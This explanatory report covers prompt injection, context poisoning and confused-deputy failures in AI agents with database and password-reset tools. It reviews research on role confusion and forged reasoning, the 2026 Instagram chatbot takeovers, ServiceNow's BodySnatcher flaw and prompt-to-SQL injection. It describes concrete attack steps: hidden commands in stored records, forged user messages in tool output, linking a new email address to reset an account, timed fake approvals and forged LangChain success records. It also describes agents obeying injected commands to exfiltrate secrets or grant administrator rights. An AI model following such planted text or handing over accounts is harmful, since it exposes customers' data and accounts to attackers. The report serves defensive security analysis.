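# Prompt injection and context poisoning against AI agents that can query databases or reset accounts

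## How text an agent reads can become an action it takes

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker writes text that the model reads and treats as an instruction, against the wishes of whoever deployed the software or is using it. The name dates from 2022. If the software is a chatbot that can only produce text, the result is a bad answer. An AI agent is a language model that can also act, in a loop of reading, deciding and calling a tool. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) places the shift from chatbots to agents in 2023, when structured function calling gave models a consistent way to call other software. Companies have since given agents the means to look up customer records, write to databases and reset passwords.

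### A support agent with three tools

An imaginary online shop uses an agent to answer its support chat. The agent has three tools. The first finds a customer by name, email address or order number. The second runs queries in SQL, the standard database query language, on the shop's tables of customers, orders and support tickets. The third takes a customer number and an email address, and sends a password-reset link for that customer's account to that address.

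A customer, Dana, writes that her parcel is late and that she has forgotten her password. The shop's software assembles the context, which is all the text the model can read when it chooses what to do. The context contains the shop's standing instructions, a description of each tool, and Dana's message. The model uses this text to produce a tool call, a structured request that names the customer-finder tool and gives Dana's email address as its argument. Ordinary software, not the model, then queries the database and adds the result, Dana's customer record, to the end of the context.

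The model then runs again on the longer text. It writes a query for the open orders under Dana's customer number, and the software adds the resulting rows to the text, including a free-text delivery note. On its next pass, the model calls the reset tool with Dana's number and the address in her record. The loop ends when the model makes no more tool calls and replies that the parcel left the warehouse on Tuesday and a link is on its way. Many companies connect the tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets an agent find available services and call them in a uniform format, but the loop stays the same.

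Nothing went wrong in this exchange, but it should worry a security engineer for two reasons. The delivery note, which anyone who places an order can write, entered the same context as the shop's own instructions. The software also ran each call because it was well formed, although nobody had established that the person in the chat was Dana.

### Injection, poisoning and jailbreaking

In a direct injection, the attacker types the message to the agent himself. He might disguise it as a note from the shop's management to get the model to run a query it shouldn't. In an indirect injection, the attacker's instructions are in something the agent reads, such as a ticket, an email or a database field. The attacker could write them into the delivery note of his own order and wait for a member of staff to ask the agent about late parcels. A later section covers injection through stored records.

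Context poisoning means planting false or hostile content in an agent's memory, its knowledge base or the history of a conversation, so that it affects later decisions. If the shop's agent keeps notes between chats, an attacker may get it to record that a certain address belongs to a colleague in the fraud team. If the planted text is an instruction, the poisoning is also an indirect injection. The text can also be a false statement with no command in it, which a filter that looks for commands would miss.

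Writers disagree about how jailbreaking relates to prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of software risks, classifies jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in which the attacker's input makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, complained that people use the term when they mean jailbreaking. Under his definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection requires an application that combines a developer's trusted text with someone else's untrusted text, while jailbreaking targets the safety filters inside the model. Blue41's *Prompt Injection 101* describes jailbreaking as a goal and injection as one method of reaching it.

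Willison's distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection is more useful for an agent with tools. An attacker who jailbreaks a model wants forbidden content, such as a recipe for a drug, while one who injects instructions into the shop's agent wants to misuse its authority, usually through an action it performs routinely. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps little here, because sending a reset link is harmful only when it goes to the wrong person.

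### One stream of text

The obvious remedy is to mark which text is an instruction and which is data. Databases had the same problem with SQL injection, in which a visitor types SQL into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that it never treats the input as a command.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C argues that no such cure is available for language models. A prompt has no separate slot for commands. The model receives a run of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers can train a model to favour instructions over anything in the data that resembles one, or they can highlight the data, but these measures add a distinction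 between instructions and data that the underlying technology does not make. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) takes the same view of delimiters and role labels, describing them as useful engineering practice that does "not create a hard security boundary".

Modern systems do, however, mark who is speaking. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes how. Before the model runs, a set of formatting rules called the chat template turns the whole conversation into one stream of tokens. It puts special tokens at the start and end of each message and a role word, such as "user" or "tool", right after the opening one. Only the template can produce those special tokens. If an attacker types an imitation, the software breaks it up into ordinary text tokens. A model can therefore identify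 who wrote a passage by looking back to the latest genuine marker and reading the role word that follows. According to the paper, a very small network with two layers could do this.

Training does not guarantee that a model will learn this rule and no other. In ordinary conversations, customers write short requests, tools return tables, and the markers match both, so a model that goes by tone gets the right answer as often as one that goes by markers. The two approaches give different answers only when someone deliberately makes the tone and the markers disagree.

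Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn the difficulty into a theorem. Suppose an ideal observer looks at one internal representation and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate the observer can reach is

P = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie. If they never overlap, TV is 1 and the error is zero; if they coincide, TV is 0 and the observer may as well toss a coin. At a TV of 0.9 the error would still be 5%. The authors add that untrusted text feeds into the same computation that settles tool calls, and that a finite amount of training cannot certify a model against an unlimited number of rewordings. They conclude that no mechanism working solely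 inside such a model can guarantee perfect prevention.

The proof is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The overlap is clear for single tokens, since the word "the" has the same representation in an instruction and in a delivery note. For later stages of the network, where the model has already mixed in the surrounding text and its markers, the proof assumes the overlap rather than establishing it. The theorem also doesn't estimate how often a real attack will work. It usefully excludes systems in which something outside the model decides whether a tool call may run.

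### Role confusion

A model may not rely strictly on role markers to identify the source of a text, so *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measures which speaker the model takes the text to come from. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside a running model. They took neutral passages from the web and wrapped each one in the tags of five different roles: system, user, the model's own reasoning, the assistant's reply, and tool output. Since the passage was the same every time, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. For any token, it then gave the probability that the model represents it as belonging to each role.

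When a text's tag and style disagreed, the probes' ratings followed the style more closely. In a short conversation about gardening, the model's reasoning scored 85% on the reasoning scale with its proper tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% with the entire conversation wrapped in user tags. Across 200 real conversations and four models, the probes rated text in the style of a user between 76% and 88% user, and never more than 20% tool, even after it was relabelled as tool output. In the shop, a politely worded request inside a delivery note would probably register as a customer's request, even though the software had labelled it as the result of a query.

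Agents also obeyed an injected command more often when it scored higher on the user scale. In one experiment, an agent had to summarise web pages that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The command stayed the same, but the text around it varied across 212 templates, some of which simply said that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time where the command scored lowest on the user scale and 70% where it scored highest. Another experiment added a paragraph of forged reasoning, written in the style of the target model. Ordinary injections had succeeded in 0 to 2% of 100 attempts on most of the models and 26% on the smallest open one. With the forgery, the rate was 56 to 70%. A judging model counted any attempt to upload the file as a success, whether or not the file arrived.

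Their best evidence that style is a cause comes from a chat version of that attack, which used requests for harmful content. When another model rephrased the forged reasoning to remove the mannerisms but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd arguments worked about as well as plausible ones.

Ye and colleagues conclude that prompt injection is a failure of perception, in which the model treats text that sounds like a role as if it came from that role. They probed only four open models, of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and later work suggests that style is one cue among several. Edelman and colleagues gave models conversations with misleading content or imitation markers, and asked whether a given snippet came from a tool. The content rarely misled Gemini 3.6 Flash but the markers often did, while GPT-5.4 was more susceptible to the content. Combining both cues can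 make an injected instruction about as effective as a real user request. On AgentDojo, a test environment for attacks on agents, Claude Opus 5 carried out 28.6% of a set of malicious tasks when the user requested them, and 29.7% when the request came from a forged user message inside a tool result. The attacker in that test could insert any characters, which some real tools would prevent. After Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized model, to ignore misleading content, it did well on new examples of the same kind but was still misled by imitations of its own markers.

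An instruction's position also affects whether a model follows it. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept the wording of conflicting instructions fixed and changed only how they reached 14 open-weight models. When two conflicting instructions shared one message, the models followed the first in 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the instructions came in separate messages, that figure was 23 to 63%. Ye and colleagues had seen a similar effect, and they use "style" as shorthand for any cue an attacker can control, so this result extends their account more than it contradicts it.

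A more serious difficulty is that a model can hold the right information and still act against it. In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) placed identical commands in two settings, one where the user wanted the command carried out and one where the user wanted it summarised. A probe told the settings apart in both models tested, scoring about 0.92 (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) even after the researchers reversed the formatting clues. They then copied the part of the internal state that carries this distinction from one run into another. In the middle layers of Qwen-2.5-7B, the distinction was already readable, but the swap never changed which tool the model chose. A few layers later, the swap changed the choice in 82 to 98% of cases. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) describes a similar gap in models playing a customer-service agent. Qwen3-4B, the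 main model studied, registered the attack early on, but the researchers could change its compliance by altering its internal state only from the nineteenth layer onward. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports a readable internal signal about how a conflict between system and user would resolve in Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the system in only a tenth of such conflicts.

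These are small models, and the later papers address somewhat different questions from Ye and colleagues' question, so they do not overturn the finding about imitation. But they are some evidence that misperception is not the whole explanation, and that a model that identified every speaker correctly might still obey the wrong one.

### The confused deputy

The problem of a program using its permissions on behalf of a user who lacks them is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named this problem and illustrated it with a case from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's staff had given a compiler, a program that translates other programs, permission to write files in its home directory so that it could record statistics about its own use. That directory also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's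 debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there, which it did, so the debugging output overwrote the billing information.

Hardy points out that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the compiler received its licence. The compiler then "serves two masters", with some authority from the user and some from the company, and it had no way to specify which authority it was using when it opened a file. A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. Users give the compiler a capability for the file where they want the output, so a user without one for the billing file cannot make the compiler write to it by typing its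 name.

The shop's agent has a worse version of the problem Tymshare's compiler had. It acts both for Dana, who is allowed to see only her own orders, and for the shop, which is allowed to see everyone's, and nothing in a query shows which of them the agent is running it for. The compiler at least did what its code prescribed. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because nobody can remove the confusion entirely, and advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

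How bad that is depends largely on the identity the tools run under. The shop's agent signs in to the database with a service account, an identity that belongs to software rather than a person. Because the agent has to serve every customer, the account can usually read every customer's rows, which gives it wider access than anyone who chats with the agent.

Row-level security is a set of database rules that determine which rows each identity may read or change. If a rule confines customers to their own orders, a query for all orders made on Dana's behalf returns only hers, whatever led the model to write it. This works only if the database can identify the query as Dana's. If the agent uses one service account for everybody, every query arrives under the same identity, so the shop's software has to supply Dana's identity separately, taking it from her login and never from the model's output.

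An attacker can steal an account through an agent without misleading the model. Suppose he has received a reset link for Dana's account. Text in the context may have misled the model into giving the tool his address. Or he may simply have asked for the link, and the shop had no authorisation check, which is a test in ordinary software of whether a person may take a given action on a given account. Or he may have already changed the email address in Dana's record by some other route, so that the agent correctly sent the link to the address on file. Training a model to resist injection does not fix a missing check or a false record.

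### Exposing records and resetting accounts

To expose records, an attacker has to get the data into the agent's context and then out to himself. If he is the one chatting with the agent, he gets the data in its reply. With an indirect injection, the reply goes to Dana or a member of staff, so he needs another channel, such as a tool that sends email, a request to a web address he controls, or a record he can open later. In Ye and colleagues' upload experiments, the agent's command line could both read the secrets file and send it to a remote server. The shop's agent has no tool for sending messages in its own words. But if its database tool can write as well as read, the agent could copy another customer's address into the delivery note of the attacker's order, and he could read it on his order page.

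To take over an account, as in the Instagram cases in the next section, an attacker needs only a tool that changes something. He doesn't have to see any record the agent has read. If the agent calls the shop's reset tool with Dana's number and the attacker's address, the tool sends him the link. The shop could remove the address argument so that links go only to the address on file, and the same call would then send Dana an email she hadn't asked for. But if the agent also has a database tool that can edit the address on file, the attacker can get around this fix with two calls, one to change the address and one to send the link.

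## Asking a support agent for someone else's account

In the spring of 2026, thieves took over thousands of Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to let them in. Meta had given the chatbot much the same power that the reset tool gives the shop agent. Because Meta had to report the thefts to the attorneys general of several American states, the public record is fuller than usual. Many commentators called the attack prompt injection, but Meta described a missing authorisation check.

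### A chatbot that could reset passwords

Owners of stolen Instagram accounts had struggled for years to get help from Meta. *Policy Letter to Meta on Account Takeover* (2024), a complaint from the national association of state attorneys general (NAAG), quotes a business owner who lost access to an account and got no answer to any letter or form. New York's attorney general received 73 complaints about takeovers on Meta's platforms in 2019, and the problem had grown by the time of the letter.

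Meta announced an AI support assistant in December 2025 and promised it would make account recovery "faster and simpler", according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026). In March 2026, Meta extended the assistant to all Facebook and Instagram accounts, with the power to reset passwords and do other account maintenance, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first news report of the takeovers. The assistant first helped users regain lost accounts in the United States and Canada, according to Dagens PS's Swedish article *Hackare fick Metas egen AI att lämna ut Instagramkonton*.

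In a March blog post, quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta AI product marketed as boosting support and safety* (2026), Meta also claimed that its AI could prevent account takeovers by noticing a login from a new location, a changed password and an edited profile. A human reviewer might think each of these harmless on its own.

The thieves used a recovery tool that Meta calls High Touch Support. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that people locked out of an account could ask the tool to email them a reset link. Such tools may well have helped many honest users. Meta told Isaac and Tan of the New York Times, in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026), that its support agents had increased the number of people in the United States and Canada who recovered hacked accounts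 by 30% in the previous year.

### From a chat to a stolen account

Pro-Iranian hackers released a video of the method on the messaging service Telegram, and the security news site Krebs on Security (2026) described it on 1 June. The attacker first uses a VPN to make his traffic appear to come from the account owner's home town or somewhere near it. He then starts a password reset for the account and chooses to chat with the assistant. In the chat, he gives the account's username and asks the assistant to link the account to a new email address, which is his own.

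The assistant then sends a one-time code to the new address. According to a news account quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot*, the attacker copies the code into the chat, the assistant shows him a button for resetting the password, and he enters a new one. He never needs access to the owner's mailbox. Dagens PS reports that the news site TechCrunch confirmed that the code arrived at the attacker's address.

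By repeating the code, the attacker proved only that he could read his own email, because he had just supplied the address himself. This looks like an identity check because services normally send codes to an address already on file, where only the owner should be able to read mail.

Meta's explanation matches the video except that the attacker received a reset link instead of a code, either of which would let him reset the password. The system should have compared the address he gave with the one on the account, but because of what Meta calls "a bug in a separate code path", it did not do this properly. When the two didn't match, it sent the link to the address he gave instead of rejecting the request. Perhaps the attackers received both a code and a link, or perhaps Meta simplified the procedure for its letter.

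The best source for the dates is the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), a public register of breaches reported by companies. Meta's entry dates the breach to 17 April 2026 and its discovery to 31 May, just over six weeks later. The method may have circulated before the breach, since Engadget, citing 404 Media, reported that Telegram users had been discussing it since March. In The Star's version of Isaac and Tan's article, hackers found the bug in March according to a photo caption but in May according to the text, which cannot be right if Meta's breach date is correct.

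For most of that time the thieves had reason to keep quiet, because short usernames, which Instagram's earliest users claimed, sell for high prices. The hackers behind the video boasted of stealing names with a resale value of more than half a million dollars. Then, over the last weekend of May, instructions spread through Telegram and someone used stolen accounts to post pro-Iranian images. The victims included the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force. The cosmetics chain Sephora and Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, also lost their accounts, according to Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026). The best-known stolen account was that of the Obama White House, dormant since 2017. Meta confirmed that it was hacked but disputed that the hacker used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers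 asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026).

### How many accounts

Published totals range from 3,500 to 34,000 because they count different things.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About 34,000 | Internal Meta documents seen by Isaac and Tan | Accounts affected in some way |
| 20,225 | Meta's entry with the Office of the Maine Attorney General | People affected, which Meta treats as an upper bound |
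| About 20,000 | The same internal documents | Accounts that the attackers breached |
| More than 3,500 | The same internal documents | Accounts whose usernames the attackers took over and changed |

In its letter to Nebraska, Meta reported 37 potentially affected users in that state and explained how it chose whom to count. It counted users whose password was reset through the support tool, who had not turned on two-factor authentication, and whose account an outsider had probably entered. Some of the real owners may have logged in themselves after using the tool as intended, so the true number could be lower. SecurityWeek applies the same explanation to the total of 20,225, which is reasonable because the letters describe one incident.

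The 20,000 breached accounts in the internal documents are probably a rounded count of the same group. That leaves about 14,000 accounts that Meta considered affected but not breached. Isaac and Tan don't explain the difference, but in some of these accounts the tool may have reset the password and two-factor authentication may then have kept the thief out.

The Maine entry doesn't specify whether the 20,225 people are all in the United States. *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026), from the legal claims site ClaimDepot, assumes that they are. Maine had 30 affected residents and Nebraska had 37, out of about 3.4 million people in the two states. At that rate, a rough estimate for the whole country would be fewer than 7,000. This is only weak evidence that the total includes other countries, because thieves who want short names and famous brands won't find them spread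 evenly across the states.

### Conflicting reports

Two-factor authentication asks for a second proof of identity at login, often a code sent to the owner's phone. According to Meta's notice, a thief who had reset a password could log in only if the owner had not turned this on. The hackers behind the video also said their method had failed on every account with multi-factor authentication. But Engadget reported that researchers claimed it also worked on protected accounts. The CyberSec Guru's *Instagram Meta AI Vulnerability* (2026) makes the same claim in its headline, and according to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*, the attackers bypassed the protection entirely.

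Meta and the hackers are probably right that two-factor authentication stopped the thieves. Hackers showing off a method have no reason to understate it, and Engadget and The CyberSec Guru first published on 1 June, four days before Meta's notice. The tool could apparently reset a protected account's password even though the thief then got no further, so an owner whose password no longer worked could easily conclude that someone had got past her second factor. Meta's total can't settle the question because the company excluded accounts with two-factor authentication.

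Reports also differ about when the attacks stopped. Meta told the states that on Sunday, 31 May, it disabled the tool and cancelled all outstanding reset links from the faulty path. Its spokesman Andy Stone said on Monday that the problem was fixed. On Tuesday, more users reported losing their accounts and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked, according to The Next Web, which cites TechCrunch's reporting. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, a 6 June article in the newsletter "this week in security", also mentions reports of continuing attacks.

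These reports are not strong evidence that Meta was wrong, because people who sell stolen accounts benefit from the impression that they can still get more, and an owner may not notice a theft for several days. But "fixed" overstated what Meta had done. It had taken the faulty path out of service by 5 June, but its letter of that date still listed repairing the email check as something it would do before relaunching the tool.

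It is less clear what Meta switched off. In its letter, Meta says it disabled the AI-assisted support tool. According to the internal documents that Isaac and Tan saw, staff had agreed to "leave all products on" and pause only one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram password. Every other entry point would stay open. Both accounts could be accurate if High Touch Support was the paused experiment, or a part of the assistant that users could reach only through it. Meta also promises in the letter to repair "the Instagram recovery entry point", which fits this narrower reading. The internal documents make it unlikely that Meta disabled the chatbot itself, which is how *this week in security* interpreted the letter.

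No regulator was publicly known to have taken enforcement action by early October 2026, although an unannounced investigation could be under way. Meta reported the breach to several states and promised to notify the affected users, but offered them no identity-theft protection. Several law firms announced they were looking into class actions, according to The Daily Hodl (2026), a cryptocurrency news site.

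There is no clear evidence of a relaunch either. Dagens PS reported around September that the same function was coming to more countries. The article bases this on Meta's stated plan to expand account recovery beyond the United States and Canada, and doesn't establish that Meta has repaired the check or turned the tool back on.

### Whether it was prompt injection

Experts described the attack as prompt injection in Inside Retail's *How the Sephora Instagram hack exposed Meta’s AI weakness*, and The CyberSec Guru and The Decoder also used the term. SecurityWeek's *Meta AI Hands Over High Profile Instagram Accounts to Hackers* instead attributed the thefts to a logic flaw and called the case a classic confused deputy. Willison (2026), in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, wrote that the attack "hardly even qualifies" as prompt injection, a term he coined, and advised companies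 not to let a support bot hand over an account in one step.

Anyone could open a chat, so the attackers' messages came from an untrusted source. If this was prompt injection, it was direct prompt injection.

The assistant also treated the messages as instructions, as it was supposed to, because a support chat exists so that customers can ask for things. In the example that 404 Media published, the attacker politely asks for a new email address on an account and offers to pass on the code, as a locked-out owner might. He doesn't pose as a member of Meta's staff, tell the model to ignore its rules or imitate a system message. He falsely claims that the account is his, and the model has no way to check that from the message. The only technical disguise was the VPN, which was meant to get past Instagram's automated protections.

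It is harder to tell whether the model acted against Meta's wishes. Meta did not want strangers to receive reset links, but it may have wanted the model to pass every request to the recovery software, assuming the software would reject an address that didn't belong to the account. The company's letter implies this by describing a tool that "worked properly and functioned as intended" while a check elsewhere failed. Stone told the New York Times that the failure "wasn't due to the AI agent itself". If so, the model did what Meta intended, and the attackers' text did not override its instructions.

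Meta has a reason to prefer this version, because it was promoting AI customer service agents to other businesses that same month, and a faulty back-end check is less embarrassing than an agent that gives accounts away. SecurityWeek also describes a larger role for the assistant, which included verifying that users owned their accounts. If its instructions required proof of ownership before linking an address, and a confident request got it to skip that step, the attack would look much more like a direct injection, or at least like a user getting a model to break its rules. The assistant's instructions and a log of its tool calls would show whether this happened, but Meta declined to give Inside Retail's source any further details.

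On the available evidence, the bug is better described as a missing authorisation check than as prompt injection. If Meta had offered the same recovery software through a web form with boxes for a username and an email address, a thief could have filled in both and received the link with no language model involved, and no one would call that prompt injection. This comparison assumes that Meta's account of the bug is correct, and a company might have tested a public web form more carefully than a chat.

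The term "confused deputy" fits either explanation, but it doesn't identify the faulty part. In Meta's version, the confused deputy is the recovery software that sent the link, and in the other it is the model.

### A more suspicious model or a fixed check

A stricter model would have had little evidence for telling thieves from owners. It received a username, a new email address and a plausible location. An honest owner who had lost both her password and her old mailbox would send the same details, and Meta built the tool for customers like her. If the model refused everyone who offered a new address, it would stop the thieves but turn her away too. If it refused only requests that sounded wrong, the thieves could reword theirs, and the successful wording would spread through Telegram as the first one did. Even a model that turned away nine in ten thieves would achieve little if each of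 them could open another chat.

Before any link goes out, a fixed check in ordinary software compares the address in the request with the addresses already on the account, and refuses the request if they don't match. The check doesn't depend on judging tone, so it works even if the model is fooled. Meta promised to add this check before relaunching the tool.

The check has to cover every action that can lead to the same result. The attackers' video shows a request to link a new address to the account. If the system linked the address first, the attacker's address would have been on file by the time of the reset, and the comparison would have approved it. This is the shop's two-call problem again. Meta's letter describes the failed comparison at the reset but doesn't mention any linking. Software that guards the reset must therefore also guard changes to the email address, and require some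 proof that the attacker can't supply. Owners who have lost access to their old mailbox need that other proof too, because the comparison alone would lock them out permanently. A later section covers identity checks for account recovery.

Schneier, a well-known security writer, was more pessimistic. He thought Meta had probably blocked this tactic, but argued that there are many others, that nobody can block them as a class, and that chatbots built on language models "are not trustworthy enough for this application". He is right about a model that decides for itself whether to believe a customer, but his argument is weaker when the model only forwards the request and other software decides. Even then, a support agent usually has several tools, and the company has to find every one that needs a check.

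Replacing the chatbot with people wouldn't have fully solved the problem either. The Next Web argues that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity, which the chatbot failed to do, but the same article lists bribed telecom employees among the older ways of stealing usernames. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that attackers already trick human support staff into giving up accounts and that AI bots are just as eager to help. A person who can reset any account on request therefore needs the same fixed check.

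### An outsider becomes an administrator

In October 2025, a few months before the Instagram thefts, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found a similar but worse flaw in ServiceNow's cloud platform, which large organisations use to run IT support and other internal work. An outsider who knew an employee's email address could impersonate that employee on the platform and direct an AI agent under that identity. AppOmni named the flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-12420, BodySnatcher. AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability* explains how it worked.

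ServiceNow's older chatbot, Virtual Agent, follows workflows that developers define in advance. Employees can reach it from outside programs such as Slack or Microsoft Teams without logging in to ServiceNow. Virtual Agent has to establish which program sent each of these messages and which employee it was sent for. The program authenticates with a secret that works like a password. A setting called auto-linking then matches the employee to a ServiceNow account.

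When ServiceNow added AI agents, it created new connections of this type for them, which had two weaknesses. Every customer's system shipped with the same secret, so anyone who learned it could contact the Virtual Agent of any customer whose connections were active. Auto-linking also required only an email address, with no second factor. An outsider who had the secret could therefore give an administrator's email address, and the platform would treat them as that administrator for the rest of the conversation.

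According to AppOmni, impersonation alone was of little use. The outsider could send a message in the administrator's name to a human support worker and hope the worker would comply. He couldn't read the answer, because the platform sent replies to an address he didn't control.

The AI agents made the flaw far more serious. Costello found an internal workflow that could start any active agent for a user with the right permissions. It didn't require the customer to deploy the agent to a chat channel first, as people had generally believed was necessary. One of the example agents that ServiceNow shipped to customers could create new records in any table of the database. Speaking as the administrator, Costello told it to create a user account and then give that account the administrator role. He put both tasks in one message so that the agent could fill in the new account's identifier, which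 the second task needed and he couldn't see.

As a safeguard, ServiceNow ran this agent's record-creating tool in a supervised mode, in which the agent must ask for confirmation before it acts. The confirmation request went to the address that Costello couldn't read, but he could predict roughly when the agent would send it. He waited a few seconds and sent his approval, then did the same before the agent assigned the role. Asking the user to confirm protects against a model that has misunderstood the user, but not against an attacker posing as the user.

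The attack chain ended with a password reset. Costello had chosen the email address in the new account's record, so he used ServiceNow's ordinary forgotten-password page to set a password, then logged in as an administrator. Checking the address against the one on file would have protected Instagram, but it would have allowed this reset because Costello's address was on file. Nothing indicated to the reset software that no genuine administrator had asked for the record.

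The platform identified the attacker as an administrator, and the commands were ones an administrator may give, so the attacker didn't have to mislead the model. Row-level security wouldn't have helped much, since it would have given the attacker the administrator's rights. According to AppOmni, a second factor at the linking stage would have stopped the attack before the agent received any instructions. Costello warns that company-wide single sign-on alone would not have been enough, because the attacker could have told the agent to create another way in.

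AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found, a ranking that deserves some caution because the company sells protection for ServiceNow's agents. Its narrower claim, that agents amplify ordinary security flaws, has good support in this case. The impersonation gave control of the platform when combined with the agent, but otherwise led only to one-way messages.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it on 30 October by changing the shared secret and removing the example agent. ServiceNow updated the systems it hosts and supplied patches to customers who run their own. AppOmni points out that the patch doesn't correct any equally powerful agents that customers built themselves, or any of their own connections into which they copied the weak linking. It recommends that companies review agents before use and switch off unneeded ones.

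The public entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), appeared on 12 January 2026 with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. In it, ServiceNow describes an outsider who impersonates a user and does whatever that user may do, but doesn't mention prompt injection. ServiceNow rated the known exploit as a proof of concept and didn't say in the entry whether real attacks had occurred. Two days later, the American cybersecurity agency CISA recorded exploitation as "none", and TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* also reports that nobody had seen any. Past misuse could be hard to find, however, because the platform would have carried out the intruder's commands under a real employee's name.

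## Turning plain language into database commands

The shop agent's reset tool takes a customer number and an address and can perform only one action with them. The database tool runs any SQL the model writes, so a customer's message can result in commands on tables that hold everyone else's data.

### From a question to a query

Developers usually connect a model to a database through a framework, ready-made software such as LangChain or LlamaIndex. In *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023), Pedro, Carreira and colleagues traced what LangChain does with a question. They were the first to study what they named prompt-to-SQL injection, in which an attacker's words lead a model to write a harmful database command.

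LangChain starts with a template, a standard text with gaps. The template describes the model as an expert in PostgreSQL, a common database system, and lists four headings: the question, the SQL query, the query's result and the answer. LangChain fills the gaps with the user's question and the schema, a description of the tables and their columns.

Suppose Dana asks which of her orders haven't arrived, and the shop's software has already found her customer number. The text that reaches the model ends with her question, and the model continues it with a query:

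```sql
SELECT order_number, status, delivery_note
FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = 4127 AND status <> 'delivered';
```

If the model kept going, it would invent a result and then an answer based on that result. LangChain therefore stops the model at the heading for the result, extracts the query and runs it on the database. It puts the returned rows under that heading and sends the whole text back to the model, which writes a reply for Dana under the last heading.

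LangChain offers this in two versions. An SQL chain runs one query per question. An SQL agent can run several, and the model receives each result before it writes the next query, as in the shop.

Now suppose a stranger opens a chat and asks for the names and email addresses of all customers. If nothing prevents it, the model writes:

```sql
SELECT name, email FROM customers;
```

This query is as well formed as the one for Dana and has none of the inserted punctuation or code that a classic SQL injection relies on. It only lacks a condition that limits the rows to one customer. Because the service account may read every row, the database returns the full list.

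### Seven attacks on a job site

Pedro and colleagues built a small job marketplace with tables of users and job postings, and a chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 through LangChain. The chatbot could read and change everything in the database. They admit this was naive, but it let them test how well the model would protect the data by itself. They ran each attack 30 times.

| Attack | Success, SQL chain | Success, SQL agent | Defences that stopped it |
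|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table, no restrictions | 100% | 100% | Read-only permissions |
| Change a record, no restrictions | 100% | 100% | Read-only permissions |
| List a whole table, no restrictions | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting; preloaded data |
| Change data despite a ban in the prompt | 100% | 100% | Read-only permissions |
| Read another user's data despite a ban in the prompt | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting; preloaded data |
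| Falsify an answer through a stored job posting | 100% | 60% | Guard model |
| Replace a user's email address through a stored job posting | Not possible | 100% | Read-only permissions; guard model |

The attacks took no skill when the prompt set no restrictions. LangChain's standard template didn't forbid destructive commands, so the chatbot did what the user asked, in SQL or plain English. The researchers count these attacks as injections, but "missing authorisation check" is a better description, as in the Instagram case, because the attacker had no instruction to override.

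The researchers then wrote restrictions into the template. One banned every statement that changes data and gave the model a fixed word to refuse with. It withstood a crude request to ignore previous instructions, but failed when the attacker added a forged record of the requested command succeeding, under LangChain's own headings, and then repeated his request. The model continued the pattern. The forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues tested three years later similarly imitates text that the attacker has no authority to write.

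Another restriction identified the logged-in user in the prompt and limited the model's queries to that user's data. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query that required the ID to be both 1 and 2, which returned nothing. But the attacker got the address by claiming to be user 2. He could contradict the correct identity because the software had supplied it only as a sentence in the prompt.

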